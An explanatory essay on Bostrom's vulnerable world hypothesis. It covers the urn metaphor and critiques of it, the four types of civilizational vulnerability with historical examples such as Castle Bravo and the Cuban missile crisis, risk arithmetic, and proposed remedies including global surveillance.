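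Bostrom has a better argument that humanity has been lucky than the fact that it has survived its inventions so far. Before physicists understood fission, nobody knew whether a bomb would be hard to make, and nobody had a plan in case it was easy. Someone who runs across a road blindfolded is gambling even if there turns out to be no traffic. In that sense, people were lucky even if an easily made nuclear bomb was never physically possible.

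The Cold War involved a different kind of luck, because people had already drawn nuclear weapons from the urn and had to avoid using them. Bostrom cites one estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war, and President Kennedy's view that the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war was between one in three and one in two. He also notes that prominent scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the probability of nuclear war was always very low.

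### What survivors can learn from surviving

In 2002 Bostrom warned against generalizing from evolution on Earth, since nobody lives on the planets where evolution failed to produce observers. Similarly, anyone who looks back will find that no invention has killed everyone, however dangerous inventions are.

This argument is much weaker for a disaster that leaves survivors. Suppose there are 100 civilizations of equal size, and half of them draw a black ball. If a black ball kills everyone, all the remaining people live in the half that did not draw one. If it kills 15 per cent of the population, about 46 per cent of the people still alive belong to civilizations that suffered a disaster, and they would know about it. The fact that no invention has devastated the whole world is therefore real evidence about the version of the hypothesis that Bostrom chose. But that evidence covers only the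 inventions people have already made, and future ones may be more dangerous.

Some people argue similarly from natural history that if a nuclear explosion were trivially easy to set off, it would have happened by accident long ago, and nobody would be here to discuss it. Nielsen considers this reasonable up to a point, but billions of years of chance events have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. Someone who understands the physics can go straight to a dangerous one.

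### Repairing the metaphor

Bostrom admits that the urn has important limitations. If a ball's colour is always a complete surprise, it makes no sense to speed up protective inventions and slow down dangerous ones. He therefore suggests several changes:

- **The balls have textures.** Texture goes with colour to some extent, so people get a clue before they pull a ball out.
- **Elastic bands join some of the balls.** Pulling out one ball brings others with it.
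- **The urn is tubular.** People must draw some balls before they can reach others, which is why no society is likely to use both jet planes and flint axes.
- **Many hands reach in at once.** The hands belong to a crowd of prospectors who hope for money, glory and citations.

These changes affect how far people can forgo a technology. Texture makes targeted relinquishment possible. If 90 of 100 draws each carry a 0.01 per cent risk of a black ball and the other ten, which feel rough, each carry a 2 per cent risk, making all 100 draws gives about a 19 per cent chance of a black ball. Leaving out the ten rough ones reduces it to less than 1 per cent. The elastic bands make forgoing a technology harder, because people may have to give up white balls too. A tubular urn may let them stop several steps before the dangerous invention. With many hands in the urn, one person's restraint does little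 unless others join in.

Ćirković thinks even the repaired urn is too crude. He argues that people should look inside it and find the black balls in advance by mapping the "tech tree", a term from computer games for a chart of which technologies lead to which others. He compares this to a car mechanic, who can have a good idea of which parts are likely to fail without knowing every detail of a car's thousands of parts. He thinks people can map technology this way because engineers develop it in steps they can explain.

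The comparison is a little too favourable. Mechanics learn from cars that have broken down, but nobody has examined a black ball. A mapmaker in 1930 would have had no reason to mark nuclear fission, which physicists had not yet discovered. A good map would also be a serious information hazard, since malicious people could use it to find dangerous technologies. But a partial map could be worth having for branches close to existing technology, such as new ways to enrich uranium, where engineers can work out the likely consequences.

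### Inventions that protect

The repaired urn still gives each ball a fixed colour, but how dangerous an invention is depends on what else exists, so drawing one ball can change the colour of others. Nielsen's example is fire, which is much less of a threat in a city with fire-resistant materials, fire engines and building regulations. Similarly, whether a new microbe causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems already deal with it.

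If the risk per draw is fixed, a black ball is certain to turn up eventually, however small the risk, but this is no longer certain if the risk falls quickly enough. For example, if the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and protective inventions halve it every 100 draws, the chance that a black ball ever turns up is only about 13 per cent.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against steering technology on the grounds that powerful and dangerous inventions such as AI may also protect people from other threats. It also emphasizes how hard it is to predict an invention's harms and benefits. A commenter accepted these points but replied that in many cases people can still be fairly confident whether a technology will raise or lower risk. The reply seems right, especially for biological weapons, since few people would argue that a new one might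 be needed to defend against something worse.

### The fragile world hypothesis

Inventions can also make one another more dangerous. In *The fragile world hypothesis* (Manheim 2020), the risk researcher David Manheim argues that civilization could collapse from the white and grey balls it has accumulated, without ever drawing a black ball.

Manheim replaces the urn with a slot-machine problem. A gambler with a limited number of coins faces a row of machines whose payouts are unknown. One machine may pay 2 to 1 slightly more than half the time, and a cautious player could stay there and make steady money. A bolder player might keep exploring and find one that pays 50 to 1 a quarter of the time, or might find nothing better. In Manheim's version for technology, a robot explores a landscape that contains both rewards and fatal traps. It misses the rewards if it is too cautious and is likely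 to be destroyed if it is too bold.

Manheim suggests another danger, that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. His basic model is a system that needs all of its parts. If each part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ). With 100 parts that each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the system's chance of failing that year is about 10 per cent, and with 1,000 such parts it is 63 per cent.

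His example is farming. A family farm once depended on the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and a farmer who lost one of these could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips, internet connections and software on distant servers. If the servers stop working, many farms could lose their irrigation controls or stock records at once, and their neighbours would have the same problem.

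Manheim's argument depends on three assumptions, and he says that the hypothesis fails if any one of them is false:

1. New technology keeps trading resilience for efficiency in at least one critical system, such as agriculture or communication.
2. Economic growth does not make resources so abundant that resilience becomes cheap.
3. People continue to have trouble finding weak points before they fail.

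The second and third could easily change. The first is already doubtful, since engineers often add backups. If each of the 1,000 parts had an independent, equally reliable backup, the yearly chance of failure would fall from 63 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Manheim answers that engineers plan backups for the faults they expect. A shared fault, such as an error in software that a part and its backup both use, could disable both. His argument is therefore stronger as a warning about unexpected shared faults than as a prediction that collapse is almost certain.

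Manheim's hypothesis also matters for relinquishment, because it leaves no particular invention to give up. People would have to maintain spare capacity and older methods while adopting new ones. He presents fragility as a way Bostrom's hypothesis could be true, and logically it can be. Bostrom's "unless" means that leaving the semi-anarchic condition is necessary to avoid devastation, but does not guarantee that leaving would be enough. People in a well-policed world with a strong global government could still starve if their food supply depended on a system that failed.

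### Is small-scale destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson commented on the 2018 draft in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (Hanson 2018), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He admired Bostrom's work and acknowledged that Bostrom had not claimed the hypothesis was true. Many people in the technology industry were saying that individuals and small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, computers and so on, but Hanson was sceptical because he had never seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

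He later added two pieces of support. In 2012 the technology writer Kevin Kelly had argued that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. This is more plausible than it sounds, because an arsonist could kill a great many people in an ancient city. Anders Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage small groups can do. A measure of weapons' theoretical lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

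This is good evidence against the claim that the world is steadily moving towards easy nukes. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one sufficiently dangerous set of capabilities at some point in the future. A graph of the destructive power of bombs up to 1938 would not have predicted Hiroshima. Cost figures can also mislead because, as a reader of Hanson's post pointed out, someone who steals a weapon does not pay for its development. Neither does someone who copies a published design. Still, people who say that the danger is already growing should be able to produce figures, and in 2018 Hanson had not seen any.

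Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that it may be a mistake to base policy on extreme but very unlikely scenarios. For every such scenario that would justify more government, someone may be able to imagine another that would justify less, and it is hard to weigh them against each other. He thought existing institutions handled extreme scenarios particularly badly, and gave the response to fears about nanotechnology as an example.

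Whether this applies to Bostrom depends on how unlikely the hypothesis is. If it has a one in a million chance of being true, opposing scenarios could easily cancel it out. If the chance is one in five, it is no longer an extreme case, and policymakers should plan for it as they would for other serious risks. Neither Bostrom nor Hanson gives a probability. Hanson's other recommendation, to improve governance so it brings more benefits and fewer harms, makes sense in either case.

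### Can anyone test it?

The urn hypothesis is a claim that something exists somewhere in a vast space of possibilities. Such a claim is easy to confirm if someone finds the thing, but almost impossible to refute by searching. People could draw a million white balls and still not know that the next one was safe.

Manheim adds that the precise version is even harder to refute than the urn version. Proof that no single invention destroys its inventors by default would rule out a black ball, but a combination of inventions might still devastate civilization.

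Nielsen agrees that the hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, because it concerns every technology people might ever develop. Even a cheap invention that killed everyone would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. But he thinks people can still use what they know to judge how plausible the hypothesis is. Fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons all depend on phenomena that would have been hard to predict, and he takes this as a reason for caution.

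Nielsen also defines a rival, the friendly world hypothesis. It holds, roughly, that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world remains semi-anarchic. This is not the exact opposite of Bostrom's claim, and Nielsen sees a range of positions between them. The friendly hypothesis is just as hard to test, so anyone who rejects Bostrom's as untestable has no better grounds for assuming that the world is safe. Nielsen says he implicitly assumed that it was safe for most of his life, and that many technology enthusiasts think this too obvious to need an argument.

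Scientists could confirm the vulnerable world hypothesis by finding a cheap and simple recipe for mass destruction. Nielsen admits that he finds this puzzle very tempting, but he thinks scientists should resist working on it.

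## What are the four types of civilizational vulnerability?

A cheap method of mass destruction is only one way the vulnerable world hypothesis could be true. In the 2019 paper, Bostrom distinguished four types of civilizational vulnerability by who does the damage and what leads them to do it. He illustrated each with a scenario, in most cases real history with a fact or two changed.

| Type | Scenario | Who acts | Why | What goes wrong |
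|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type-1** | Easy nukes | Individuals and small groups | Hatred, delusion, extortion, curiosity | Enough of them succeed to ruin civilization |
| **Type-2a** | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors, usually states | Fear of a rival, or hope of gain | One of them attacks, or takes a huge risk |
| **Type-2b** | Worse global warming | Very many ordinary people and firms | Money, status, convenience | Their small harms add up |
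| **Type-0** | Surprising strangelets | Responsible people | They expect a net benefit | The technology has a hidden danger |

### Type-1: easy nukes

A Type-1 vulnerability exists if some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under the semi-anarchic default condition, the few people in the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. The easy nukes story is an example.

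The more harm a technology does per use, the harder it can be to make and still create a Type-1 vulnerability. If anyone could make a portable hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would clearly be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people instead needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks this might fall just short of a Type-1 vulnerability, because most cities would probably survive. But if the same group could in a year make a microbe that kills billions after a single release, he expects that some group would destroy civilization within a few years.

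Some groups have had the motive. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. Aum also tried to spread anthrax and failed, so a "moderately easy" plague would have to be much easier to make than biological weapons were in the 1990s.

In the easy nukes scenario, a single bomber could not devastate civilization, because planting bombs in hundreds of cities without getting caught would still be very hard. Hundreds of bombers could do it, even without knowing of one another. Bostrom argues that people vary so much that a small fraction will do almost anything, however foolish or cruel. He compares them with the hackers who already shut down city services for ransom, for political reasons or out of curiosity, though he thinks far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon. Once someone had destroyed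 a city, everyone would know it was possible, and others might copy the attack.

He considers it plausible that no punishment would deter some people, and that they make up more than one in a million of the population. One in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000. If each bomb killed a million people, 1,200 bombs would reach his threshold of 15 per cent of the world's population, so fewer than one in six of the 8,000 would have to succeed.

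The number of people or governments both willing and able to end civilization matters more than the number who are willing. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) multiplies the number able to end civilization (*E*) by the chance that each does so in a given year (*P*). If they act independently and the first attempt always succeeds, civilization survives *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median time until the end is about 0.7/(*EP*) years.

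If the residual is one person in a million and its members act over about ten years, each person's yearly chance of acting is about one in 10 million, a figure Sotos also uses. The table applies this rate to groups of different sizes.

| People able to end civilization | Expected number in the residual | Median time until one of them does it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Practically none | 3.5 million years |
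| 10,000 | 0.01 | 690 years |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 39 years |
| 1 million | 1 | 7 years |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 8 hours |

Sotos estimates that about two people are able to end civilization today, the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how fast that number could rise, he counted the people who had published five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found about 180,000. He notes that far fewer were engineering artificial organisms, but thinks a few innovations could quickly raise the number able to end civilization to 10,000. At that level, the cumulative chance of disaster would reach 1 per cent in about ten years.

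Both estimates rest on a guess about human nature. People who want to kill everybody may be less likely than others to finish a doctorate in molecular biology, in which case the table exaggerates the danger from specialists. The table may also understate that danger, because Sotos counts stupidity and incompetence as causes along with malice, and a careless scientist need not be part of the apocalyptic residual. The last row depends less on the guess. If anyone could use a technology to end civilization, civilization's median survival time would be less than a year even if the true yearly chance were a thousand times smaller.

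### Type-2a: safe first strike

A Type-2a vulnerability exists if, at some level of technology, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so under the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom writes that it would not be very alarming for a handful of people to be able to launch a nuclear attack if only one in a million people with that power would choose to use it. It becomes alarming when normal people in their position would have good reason to attack.

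During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built enough nuclear weapons to devastate the other, and together they had about 70,000 warheads in 1986. By the mid-1960s both had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, so each could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. Many strategists think this made the rivalry stable, because neither side could gain by attacking first. Before the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned much more towards striking the Soviet nuclear forces in a crisis.

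Missile submarines were especially useful because it seemed practically impossible to find and sink them all at once. For a time the United States also kept some nuclear bombers constantly in the air, but this was very expensive and made accidents more likely. Either side could also protect its missiles in hardened silos, but enough silos to guarantee retaliation would hold enough missiles to threaten the other side's forces. In 1985 the Soviet Union introduced missiles on road vehicles, which are harder to hit.

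In the safe first strike scenario, Bostrom imagines a world where submarines are easy to track and each nuclear explosion destroys other nuclear weapons over a much wider area than in reality, so one warhead can eliminate many. Launches are also very hard to detect, so a country cannot fire back while the enemy's missiles are still in flight. Whichever side attacks first survives fairly well, and the other is destroyed.

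An example with invented numbers shows why this would be so dangerous. Suppose that being attacked does 100 units of harm to a country and peace does none. If the victim can retaliate, the attacker also suffers about 100 units, so attacking is never worthwhile. If a first strike is safe, the attacker may suffer only 10 units, from fallout and lost trade. A government that wants peace then does better by attacking if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that its rival will attack. The rival can do the same calculation, and its fear gives the first government more reason to be afraid, so both can rush into a war that neither wanted.

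Leaders' beliefs matter as much as the facts. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said that for a time the Navy knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. The Soviet deterrent may therefore have been much weaker than it looked, but if Soviet leaders did not know this, it gave them no reason to strike early. Conversely, Cold War planners largely ignored nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, so they could have judged a first strike safe when it would have ruined their own country too.

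Countries might attack for gain as well as out of fear. Some scholars think that conquest is less profitable than it used to be and that this helps explain why large wars have become rarer. Bostrom imagines a manufacturing or energy technology that makes land and raw materials much more valuable, so that a country could profit from nuclear aggression. He suggests that future weapons favouring the attacker might include biological weapons, atomically precise manufacturing, huge swarms of killer drones and artificial intelligence.

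The harm in a Type-2a vulnerability can also be a risk that one actor imposes on everyone else. Bostrom notes that a race to develop superintelligence could fit this description. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Suppose it estimates a 10 per cent risk of disaster if it launches now and a 20 per cent risk if its rival launches first. Launching looks like the responsible choice, even if both could reduce the risk to 2 per cent by waiting together. The rival may likewise estimate a 10 per cent risk from its own launch and a 20 per cent risk from the leader's.

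### Type-2b: worse global warming

A Type-2b vulnerability exists if, at some level of technology and under the semi-anarchic default condition, a great many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is civilizational devastation. No single actor could cause or prevent the disaster.

Bostrom illustrates this by imagining that the Earth's climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that it warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. The problem would be worse if coal and oil were cheaper or clean energy were harder to produce. It would also be worse if the gases built up for a long time with little visible effect and the temperature then rose suddenly. He adds that geoengineering might have to be impossible for warming to threaten civilization.

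Bostrom admits that such a sensitive climate would probably have prevented human civilization from arising, because the air once contained about ten times as much carbon dioxide as it does now. A more realistic version involves compounds that are rare in nature, such as chlorofluorocarbons, which damaged the ozone layer and are also very potent greenhouse gases. If industry had needed far more of them, and their effect on the climate had been large and delayed, people might have discovered the danger too late.

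Ordinary incentives can be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of a year's income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. If *X* is zero, few people will take it. He suspects that at least half the world would take it for less than 1 per cent, judging by how little most people give to global charity. He concedes that people may be more reluctant to cause a harm than to leave one unrelieved, so *X* might have to be larger.

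The temptation is strong because other people bear nearly all the cost. Suppose 8 billion people have equal incomes, everyone loses half their income for ten years if 4 billion take the action, and the damage is proportional to the number who take it. Each person who takes it then costs the world ten years' income in total, a thousand times the 1 per cent of a year's income they gained. Their own share of that damage is about a billionth of a year's income.

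The incentive need not be money. In another scenario, a mob kills anyone who refuses to join and grows stronger with every recruit. Joining is sensible for each person it reaches, although everybody would be better off if nobody joined. Bostrom worries that an invention, perhaps a financial mechanism built on cryptography, might make criminal enterprises grow in a similar way. The mob's murders stretch the phrase "slightly damaging", but each one does little damage compared with the devastation of civilization.

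### Type-0: surprising strangelets

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, realized that a nuclear explosion would produce temperatures like those at the centre of the sun. He worried that this might start a self-sustaining thermonuclear reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, informed his superior and ordered further calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first test confirmed this in 1945. A 1946 report on the problem still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

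Nine years after the first test, American scientists got a different calculation wrong. They expected Castle Bravo, a secret test of an early hydrogen bomb that used lithium, to yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that only lithium-6, one of lithium's two main isotopes, would contribute to the reaction, but lithium-7 contributed more. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, about 1,000 times the Hiroshima explosion. It destroyed much of the test equipment, and its fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

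Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the scientists made their mistake about Castle Bravo and not about igniting the atmosphere. He calls the alternative "Castle Bravissimo", a scenario in which a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere, physicists overlook this as they overlooked lithium-7, and life on Earth ends in 1945.

This seems to be a perfect example of a Type-0 vulnerability, in which a technology carries a hidden risk such that the default outcome of its discovery is inadvertent civilizational devastation. But Bostrom counts the devastation as inadvertent only if it comes from bad luck rather than a failure of coordination. A case meets this condition if the key actors would still have gone ahead had they been adequately coordinated, because they believed that the benefits outweighed the costs.

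Bostrom applies the test by supposing that careful calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The Manhattan Project's leaders would presumably have wanted everybody to wait. But they would also have feared that a 1 per cent risk would not stop Hitler, and might have gone ahead to keep Germany from having the only bomb. That would make the disaster a Type-2a vulnerability, in which rivalry led someone to risk the whole world. If the physicists had seen no risk, even a united world might have tested the bomb, and the disaster would be Type-0. Castle Bravissimo is an ambiguous example because the story doesn't specify which of these is true.

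For a cleaner example, he imagines that a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter, and destroys the planet. The scenario is named after strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. Analysis indicates that the chance of such a disaster is negligible, but the analysis could be wrong. If physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, and there is one chance in 1,000 that they have made a mistake that hides a risk of one in 1,000, the overall risk is about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possible mistake.

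Even the accelerator example involves some coordination problems. Bostrom points out that the officials who fund accelerators may value satisfying scientific curiosity more than taxpayers do, and that countries compete for prestige by building them. A coordinated world might therefore run fewer such experiments.

In 2002, Bostrom judged risks by people's best estimate at the time, so he counted the 1945 nuclear test as an existential risk. A Type-0 vulnerability depends instead on what the technology would actually do. Teller worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but it cannot, so there was never a Type-0 vulnerability of that kind.

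Only the Type-0 definition leaves out the semi-anarchic default condition. This makes sense, because people in a world with excellent police and a strong global government could still run a fatal experiment.

### Cases that fit more than one type

The types classify ways for things to go wrong, so one technology can belong to several. The assembler in Bostrom's 2002 paper is an example. If any small group could use one to make self-replicating weapons, the world would have a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom also thought nanotechnology would give rival states strong reasons to strike first, which would be a Type-2a vulnerability. If a well-meaning manufacturer accidentally released a replicator because nobody had understood the danger, the disaster might be Type-0.

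Superintelligence could be a Type-2a vulnerability if developers launched a dangerous machine only because they didn't trust one another to wait. It could instead be Type-0 if even a single cautious world project would have launched the same machine, wrongly believing it safe. The distinction is important for relinquishment because an agreement to slow down would remove the pressure to race, but it would help with a hidden danger only if people used the extra time to find it.

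Some cases fall between Type-2a and Type-2b. Bostrom imagines rulers who each kill a large part of their own population to keep power or gain resources. Today this would usually cause a revolt and an economic collapse, but AI police and robot workers might remove those restraints. He classes this as a special case of Type-2a, although it resembles Type-2b in that no single ruler would devastate civilization but their combined killings might. He thinks the same technology would probably weaken the motive, since a ruler with loyal machines would not need to kill people to stay in power and could easily afford to feed them.

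Suppose that 10,000 firms use a profitable process, and each has a one in 100,000 chance per year of accidentally releasing a deadly microbe. Together they have about a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. The owners are neither malicious nor especially powerful, and the danger is not hidden. This case fits Type-2b best, if running a tiny risk of killing billions counts as a "slightly damaging" action. The definition of Type-2b would be clearer if it mentioned small risks as well as small harms, just as Bostrom's discussion of Type-2a mentions large risks.

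### Is the list complete?

The four types cover most combinations of motive and power. In Type-1, the people who do the damage have unusual motives. In Type-2, they have ordinary motives but follow bad incentives, and they are either few and powerful (Type-2a) or many and weak (Type-2b). A disaster is Type-0 if people would have taken the same action even with good coordination.

A technology that makes life much better for a century and then devastates civilization is harder to classify if everyone alive knows this and agrees to use it. Their motives are ordinary and they have coordinated perfectly, but the people who suffer have not been born yet and cannot object. One could class this as Type-2b, but the usual explanation, that people fail to cooperate, would apply only if cooperation includes later generations.

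Bostrom deliberately left out natural dangers such as a meteor barrage. He thought technological vulnerabilities were probably the greater risk, but he was less sure of this for devastation than for existential catastrophe.

Manheim presents his fragile world as a fifth possibility and gives some evidence that companies overlook what their suppliers depend on. Car makers had tried to protect their supply of parts, but when the 2011 tsunami in Japan closed one factory, they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from it. Research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms found that 12 to 13 per cent of their direct suppliers relied on the same second-tier suppliers.

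His explanation resembles Type-2b, and he compares it to climate change himself. A firm that fails loses at most its own business, but its failure may also harm many others, so it spends less on reliability than would be best for everybody. Bostrom's test can help classify such cases. If the car makers would have paid for a second pigment factory had they been able to share the cost, their problem was one of incentives, and similar failures on a civilizational scale would be Type-2b. If nobody knew that they all depended on one factory, coordination alone would not have helped, and the case is closer to Type-0. Fragility therefore may not need a fifth type.

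Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) offer a rival scheme that starts with the victims in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. They object that research on existential risk tends to look for a single origin event with a definite path to extinction, and they propose studying vulnerabilities and exposures as well as hazards. In disaster research, an earthquake is a hazard, badly built houses are a vulnerability, and the people living near the fault are exposed. In a later book version, Liu and colleagues call it unhelpful to concentrate on explosive catastrophes that could kill all humans at the same time.

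They use "vulnerability" for a weakness in human systems, whereas Bostrom's types mostly describe how a hazard arises, so both schemes can describe the same disaster. An engineered microbe that one person could release would be Type-1 in Bostrom's scheme if it would devastate civilization. If better hospitals and stored food could keep deaths well below 15 per cent, it would no longer create a civilizational vulnerability. Type-1 therefore depends on how well people can withstand the weapon, as well as on the weapon and the number of people willing to use it, although Bostrom's definition mentions only the weapon, its users and the world order.

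## What did the 2019 paper say would make a vulnerable world safe?

Bostrom calls the world stabilized against a vulnerability if people have changed how the world is run enough to keep the vulnerability from causing a catastrophe. In the 2019 paper he considers four routes:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that the world no longer contains the usual human variety of them.
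3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

Bostrom thinks restricting technology and changing people's motives offer only limited protection. In his view, a general ability to survive technologies that destroy civilization by default would require both policing and governance far beyond what exists today.

### Restricting technology

Bostrom calls general relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising". He considers it unrealistic because people almost everywhere would have to stop inventing, and he thinks it would be an existential catastrophe even if it succeeded.

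Bostrom does endorse giving up particular lines of work, such as biological weapons and the laser enrichment of uranium. He would even like uranium enrichment to somehow become harder and more expensive, because he thinks the world would probably be better off. He is also suspicious of tools that let amateurs engineer organisms at home. The benefit he can think of is house plants that glow in the dark, and he doubts this justifies giving risky abilities to unaccountable people.

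These examples are easy because people would lose so little. When dangerous research is also valuable, Bostrom falls back on differential technological development, which mostly delays the danger. He notes that even if devastation were unavoidable, many people would want it to happen later, when they and their loved ones might already be dead.

Ćirković thinks Bostrom dismisses this route too quickly. All three features of the semi-anarchic default condition concern what happens after an invention exists: whether police can stop people from using it, whether governments can cooperate over it, and what its users want. None concerns how people decide what to invent. Ćirković would rather use his proposed map of the "tech tree" to influence what gets invented than wait for a threat and then try to contain it.

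He answers those who think such a map impossible with a list of confident predictions that turned out to be wrong. Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, and Orville Wright thought no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. But the examples also count against the map, because Wright knew as much about aeroplanes as anybody and still misjudged what they would soon do. Even an accurate map would only identify the black ball. Somebody would still have to keep everyone from developing it, a step that Ćirković sets aside.

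### Changing motives

For Type-1 vulnerabilities, where a few malicious people can do enormous damage, Bostrom expects changing people's motives to help little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent.

Suppose the residual has 8,000 members, one in a million of the world's people, and that a black ball would devastate civilization if at least *K* of them used it. For a microbe that could kill billions after a single release, *K* is 1. For a bomb that destroys one city, it might be in the hundreds or thousands. Nobody knows *K* for a technology that does not exist yet, so Bostrom suggests treating every order of magnitude as roughly equally likely (a log-uniform prior). *K* is then as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000.

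The range from 1 to 8,000 covers about 3.9 orders of magnitude. Halving the residual averts the disaster only if *K* is between 4,000 and 8,000, an interval of 0.3 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 2), or about 8 per cent of the range. That share would be 10 per cent if the range covered three orders of magnitude and 5 per cent if it covered six.

The same calculation gives the effect of larger reductions.

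| Reduction in the residual | Members left | Type-1 risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 800 | 26% |
| 99% | 80 | 51% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 77% |

The arithmetic is the same whether people leave the residual because they change their minds or because the police catch them. Police who stopped 99 per cent of attackers would therefore remove only about half the risk, which helps explain why Bostrom insists on policing that almost never fails.

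The estimate assumes that people know very little about *K*. If they knew that a particular weapon would need 5,000 users, halving the residual would prevent the disaster. The estimate also ignores time. By the formula Sotos used, halving the number of people likely to end civilization doubles the median wait until one of them does it. That delay could be worth much more than 8 per cent if a defence is being developed.

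Bostrom makes an exception for the first few years of a technology, when only certain specialists can use it. Laboratories could then reduce the risk by screening applicants more closely. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI traced to a scientist at an American army laboratory, the United States has required institutions that handle dangerous pathogens to assess employees with access to them. Federal agencies also vet these employees. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in this system. People it would exclude can look for a country with laxer rules, and it focuses on samples of microbes even though information and equipment increasingly matter more.

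Changing motives would help more with Type-2a vulnerabilities, because only a few governments may have to change. The safe first strike scenario would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Bostrom thinks this would be difficult, but easier than reforming nearly everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

For Type-2b, he returns to the action that saves each person a fraction *X* of a year's income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. If half the world would take it at 1 per cent, and a dramatic growth in altruism raised that threshold to 2 per cent, the change would save civilization only if *X* lay between 1 and 2 per cent. Even this shift would be hard to produce, because advertisers, religions and schools already compete to shape what people want. He adds in a note that a small increase in benevolence might help indirectly, by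 making people more willing to support stronger government.

### Does oppression enlarge the residual?

Ćirković complains that Bostrom pays little attention to what makes people want to destroy civilization. Who belongs to the residual can change, and he proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She is a Chinese astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humankind, and invites aliens to invade the Earth.

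Ćirković therefore wants governments to resist totalitarian movements and deradicalize people who have already turned against humanity. He also warns of a vicious circle in which more surveillance leads to creeping totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people and so makes the world more vulnerable.

A novel can illustrate this mechanism but cannot show how common it is. Aum Shinrikyo, one of the few groups known to have sought weapons of mass destruction, grew up in democratic Japan. By Bostrom's arithmetic, doubling the residual would raise Type-1 risk by only about 8 per cent, which also weakens the objection. Surveillance that doubled the number of attackers but stopped 99 per cent of them would still be a large improvement. The circle would be much more dangerous if oppression multiplied the residual many times, or if the surveillance was oppressive but ineffective.

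### Preventive policing

Bostrom also considers narrower measures, but restricting materials, punishing offenders and keeping secrets are not general solutions, as the easy nukes story showed. One developer's caution helps little when less cautious developers follow close behind. He concludes that the only general protection against a Type-1 vulnerability is to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction.

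How well this would work depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether they look different from innocent activities. Bostrom thinks a government making full use of existing technology could already stabilize a considerable part of the Type-1 range.

He describes an extreme version, the High-tech Panopticon, whose name recalls Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to computers, which interpret them in real time. If the software detects something suspicious, it alerts a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body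 parts and can hide faces until an investigation requires them. Both software and people monitor the officers for abuse.

Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of ways such a system could be applied. In a note he suggests a variation in which 100 randomly chosen citizens watch each suspicious clip with the identities removed. The authorities would receive the full recording only if at least ten of the citizens thought it needed investigation.

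### What would the Panopticon cost?

Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring fell to around $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He gives no source for the $140, which he uses as an example of what monitoring might one day cost.

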